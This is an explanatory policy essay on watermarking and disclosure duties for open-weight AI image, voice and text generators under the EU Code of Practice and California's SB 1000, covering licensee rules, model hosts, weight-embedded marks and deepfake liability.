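| Detector that works without marks | Compulsory for developers whose models others can build on | Optional | Optional |
| Relying on a developer's marks | Allowed if the developer takes responsibility for them | Allowed if the developer has joined the Code and shown that the marks comply | Allowed, but the system's provider remains responsible |

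Open licences are excepted for a good reason. The AI Act describes them as letting people freely use, modify and redistribute what they receive, and a licence that forbade users to delete one function would restrict the freedom to modify. But a notice in the documentation only works on people willing to follow it. The supporter who deletes the marking step breaks no term of the licence, and the notice may even help them find that step.

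The final version also changes what the Code means by model-level marking. The second draft listed training among the stages at which a signatory could embed a watermark. The final Code's examples are watermarks that software adds to finished content and watermarks embedded during generation. Both depend on whoever runs the model to apply them. Developers may still train marks into the weights, but the Code no longer lists this as an example.

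### California's rules for licensees

California does not separate models from systems in the same way. The Legislature defines a generative AI system as "an artificial intelligence that can generate derived synthetic content", which seems to cover a downloadable model. SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million users, so a developer who publishes a voice model probably has to comply however few people use it. The Act requires the developer to put a hidden disclosure in audio its system creates, with no exception for audio made on other people's computers. The developer's best defence is that the duty extends only to what is technically feasible.

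Someone else may remove the marking after release, and the original 2024 Act dealt with this through contracts. Under the California Legislature's text, a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. These rules suit a company with a few business customers but are awkward for a model that strangers download under a standard open-source licence.

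In June 2026, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to a draft of SB 1000 that still required licence revocation. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on shared code without fear of losing permission. They also said revocation was unnecessary because the Act already applies directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. They asked California to copy the EU Code and accept a notice in the documentation instead.

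The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected this criticism and called the law "a good one" on balance. WITNESS (2026) found its analysis persuasive because none of the generative systems that the bill would reach in practice is open source today, and open licences already have ways to accommodate such obligations. WITNESS called licence termination "a necessary tool".

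The claim that none of these systems is open source depends on a strict definition. Developers often publish a model's weights but keep the training data private or restrict how people may use the model, and many free-software advocates don't accept such a release as open source. But enforcement is difficult whatever people call the model. A developer who has granted permanent permission to use it may be unable to withdraw that permission from one user, and even a developer who has kept the right to withdraw it cannot delete the files from that user's computer.

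The enacted version of SB 1000, in the text published by CalMatters, gives providers an alternative to revocation:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee of the breach.
3. A licensee that receives this notice must repair the system or stop using and distributing it, including any copies. It has 96 hours to tell the provider which it has done.
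4. If the licensee does not reply, or replies that it has done neither, the provider reports it to the state attorney general.

A developer that has granted an irrevocable licence can choose to send a notice, and the statute then requires the licensee to stop. This largely answers the coalition's objection, although developers would have had less to do under its proposal to put a notice in the documentation.

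The steps can take a week, which may be reasonable for a company that has stripped the marking from a voice app but is too slow for a false withdrawal released two days before an election. The procedure will also rarely begin for someone working at home, like the supporter, because the developer does not know they exist and SB 1000 does not require providers to monitor or investigate their licensees. The developer is more likely to hear about a business, for instance from a competitor that notices unmarked output.

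SB 1000 weakened enforcement in one respect by removing the provision that expressly let officials seek a court order against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence. That leaves the Act's general penalty of $5,000 per violation. A court order would be more useful against a company that could easily pay the penalty and keep using the system.

### Websites that host models

California's rule for model-hosting sites takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 1000 did not change its wording. A host must not "knowingly make available" a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures. Any website or app counts as a host if it offers Californians the source code or weights of such a system, whether or not they pay. There is no minimum size, so the rule could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

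Even so, SB 1000 probably widened the rule. When the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, a host could argue that a little-known model did not have to include disclosures. Without the threshold, that argument is much weaker for any image, video or audio generator. Text-only models should remain unaffected, since California does not require disclosures in text.

Whether any open-weight model can comply depends on how courts read the Act. The Act requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but a person who has the weights can always alter the software around them. If courts read those words strictly, hosts would have to withdraw nearly every open image and voice generator. If courts also take into account the limit to what is technically feasible, a developer could comply by supplying the best marking available,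 even though users could delete it.

The second reading is more plausible. In June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the disclosure requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible, and it did not describe the bill as a ban on open models. Still, a host may not want to be the first to test that reading in court.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) describes a July 2025 version of the bill that would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures. The enacted law contains no such ban, so a site could refuse to host an unmarked voice model but still offer a small program that disables the marking in another model. Anyone who used that program might break California's separate new law against deleting digital watermarks.

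The word "knowingly" means that a host does not have to test every model. Most hosts will probably learn about a problem when a researcher or official tells them that a model adds no marks. The rule then works much like a takedown order, except that the host removes a model instead of a clip. Removing a model can prevent more harm than removing a single clip, because later users can no longer get the model from that site.

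It also exposes the rule to a legal challenge. A host could argue that Section 230 protects it because other people supplied the weights that California requires it to stop distributing. AB 2655, which imposed a similar requirement for users' election deepfakes, failed. California could reply that the rule concerns how a product works, not what anyone has said, but a court would first have to decide whether model weights count as "information" under Section 230.

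The penalties for hosts are unclear too. The Act counts each day of a violation separately for providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, but not for hosts. A host might therefore owe $5,000 once for each offending model, rather than for each day. Even so, a site with a very large library could decide that removing every doubtful model is cheaper than examining each one. People could still share copies they had already downloaded or get the model from a site outside California.

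### Marks trained into the weights

If developers could put durable marks into the weights, hosts would not need separate marking software. With a text model, the developer can generate a large amount of text with an ordinary watermark and train the model on it. The model gradually learns to favour the watermark's "green" words without the software. With an image or voice model, the developer can retrain the last component, which converts internal numbers into pixels or sound waves, so that everything it produces carries a hidden signal.

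The user would then get marked output even with their own software. But such a mark cannot include the time and date of creation, which California requires the hidden disclosure to give, directly or through a link, because fixed weights cannot supply them. Separate software would have to add them, and the user could leave that software out. The weights could still embed a code that identifies the model, which is closer to the EU Code's simpler statement that AI made the content.

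Fine-tuning is a greater problem. People train a model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a new style or task. This changes the weights, and the training isn't designed to preserve the mark. Research on text models in 2025 found that existing marks survived better when users compressed a model to fit a smaller computer than when they fine-tuned it. Marks made with some newer methods last longer under moderate fine-tuning, but they are not guaranteed to survive training meant to remove them.

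The earlier example, a 200-token passage with 130 green tokens, scored 4.2. If fine-tuning lowered the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%, a passage of the same length would contain about 110 and score only 1.4. The excess over the expected 50% would be a third as large, so the detector would need a passage nine times as long, about 1,800 tokens, to reach 4.2 again.

People can remove a mark this way without meaning to. Some voice-cloning tools work by fine-tuning a general model on recordings of one speaker. The supporter who made the candidate's clip with such a tool might erase the mark just by following the instructions. A developer could strengthen the mark, but a stronger mark is more likely to affect sound quality.

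Someone who wants to remove the mark has an even greater advantage. In the glossary of the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues called the security of marks in downloadable models "inherently limited", because the secret key must at least implicitly come with the model. The user can generate unlimited marked samples, compare them with output from an unmarked model, and adjust the weights until the difference disappears. No company is watching or limiting their attempts.

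A new duty also cannot add marks to weights that people have already downloaded. Even if all of this year's voice models carried durable marks, the supporter could still use one from last year.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight general-purpose models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Old or unmarked models would matter less if they were much worse than hosted ones.

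Although the gap may be different for voice cloning, withholding a new ability from open models, or marking it only in hosted ones, is likely to gain little time. To deceive people, a model doesn't have to match the best competitor, only produce a voice that listeners accept. A fake recording was already circulating before Slovakia's 2023 election, and the software has since improved faster than voters' ability to recognize fake voices.

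The largest open models need far more computing power than most households have, so many people use them through a hosted service. Voice models can be much smaller, so it may be easier to fake a candidate's voice at home than to fake a long, realistic video of them.

### The value of partial coverage

Supporters of marking can reply that a duty need not reach everyone to be useful. Most people prefer a website or phone app to installing a model, and the operators of these services can add marks. There are few good figures on how many people run generators at home, but there is evidence about one harmful use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that people have used open-source models to build websites and apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Such sites received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024.

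The visitors could in principle have downloaded a model and left no record with a company. Many evidently chose convenience instead, even for something shameful and sometimes illegal. The committee took the figure from a lawsuit against operators of these sites. It counts visits rather than people, and it cannot show how many others used models privately. But it suggests that a product's popularity depends on someone making it easy to use, and the law can often reach that person.

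Services built on other developers' models could also do much more to mark their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues often found the original developer's mark missing from image generators of this kind. Enforcing the duty against the companies that run these services would increase coverage without requiring anything of people who run models at home.

However, the average user's behaviour is a poor predictor of what people who want to deceive voters will do. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people each plan to publish one deceptive clip, and 900 of them would normally use a hosted service. If compulsory marks led a third of those 900 to switch to a local model, 600 clips would still be marked when downloaded and 400 would not. The people who switched would probably include the most careful deceivers, whose clips may do the most damage.

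A marking duty is unlikely to stop criminals who stand to gain enough to justify spending a few days installing software. The committee describes a company that lost $25.6 million after a video conference in Hong Kong in which every participant except the victim was a deepfake. The duty is more likely to stop an impulsive supporter who wants to make an opposing candidate look foolish and uses the first website in the search results.

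### Duties for app makers, hosts and developers

App makers are the most promising target for marking duties among those who work with open models. They choose whether marking is on by default, and they usually publish under a name because they want people to find their work. The EU already treats them as providers. In California, they can rely on someone else's verification tool.

A penalty of $5,000 a day could frighten a volunteer into abandoning a useful program or publishing it anonymously. Legislators could reduce this risk by fining unpaid developers only if they ignore a notice and miss a reasonable deadline. Legislators would also have to accept weaker signatures, because a skilled user may be able to extract the private key from an app that runs on their own computer.

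Hosts could ask each uploader whether the model marks its output and show the answer on the download page, which would be less drastic than removing unmarked models. App makers would then know which models would help them comply. Some answers might be false, but hosts could correct them when researchers reported a problem.

Removing every unmarked model would harm research, including research on marks. Nemecek and colleagues could measure the effects of Google's text watermark because they had open models to run with and without it. Researchers need the same freedom with images and voices, which California's rule does cover. People who build detectors also need unmarked AI content to test them on.

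The EU excludes systems used only for research, but the version of California's Act published by CalMatters has no similar exemption. A host could reserve unmarked models for verified researchers, but students, journalists and amateurs without a university address would lose access, some of whom find faults that the developers have missed.

Developers could also supply forensic detectors, which look for traces of a particular model in unmarked content. The first draft of the EU's Code required this of developers whose models others could build on. The requirement suits open-weight models better than most marking duties because a detector does not depend on the user's cooperation, and the developer can generate as many samples as it needs to train one. But fine-tuning may alter the traces, and the technology is still immature. For now, an election board might use a detector to identify clips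 that deserve investigation, but it should not punish anyone on that evidence alone.

Platforms can also search for such traces, or ask uploaders to declare AI content as China and India require. But someone who has deliberately removed a mark will probably lie in the declaration.

### Liability for use and signed recordings

The older deepfake laws still apply to someone who runs a model at home, because they concern what a person publishes. If the false withdrawal appeared as a video in Texas within 30 days of the vote, a prosecutor would not have to identify the model or show that anyone had removed a mark. Minnesota's law also covers audio. These laws put no direct burden on open research, since releasing a voice model is not the offence.

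But investigators would have to find the speaker, perhaps through the records of a social media account, a telephone company or an advertising payment. None of these depends on the AI provider, although a careful user in another country could evade all of them. The First Amendment also limits how broadly American legislators can write such laws, as the ruling against AB 2839 showed. A narrow offence covering false statements about when or how to vote would be legally safer, but it might not cover a fake withdrawal.

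Signing genuine recordings avoids the need to find the deceiver. But California law requires provenance data only from devices first produced for sale in 2028 or later, so unsigned recordings will remain common for years. A listener who treated every unsigned clip as fake would reject much genuine evidence.

A signature also cannot prove that a conversation never happened. The candidate could publish a signed video denying the withdrawal, and journalists could confirm that it came from the campaign. Some voters would still have heard only the fake, so the campaign would need platforms and broadcasters to spread the denial before the polls closed.
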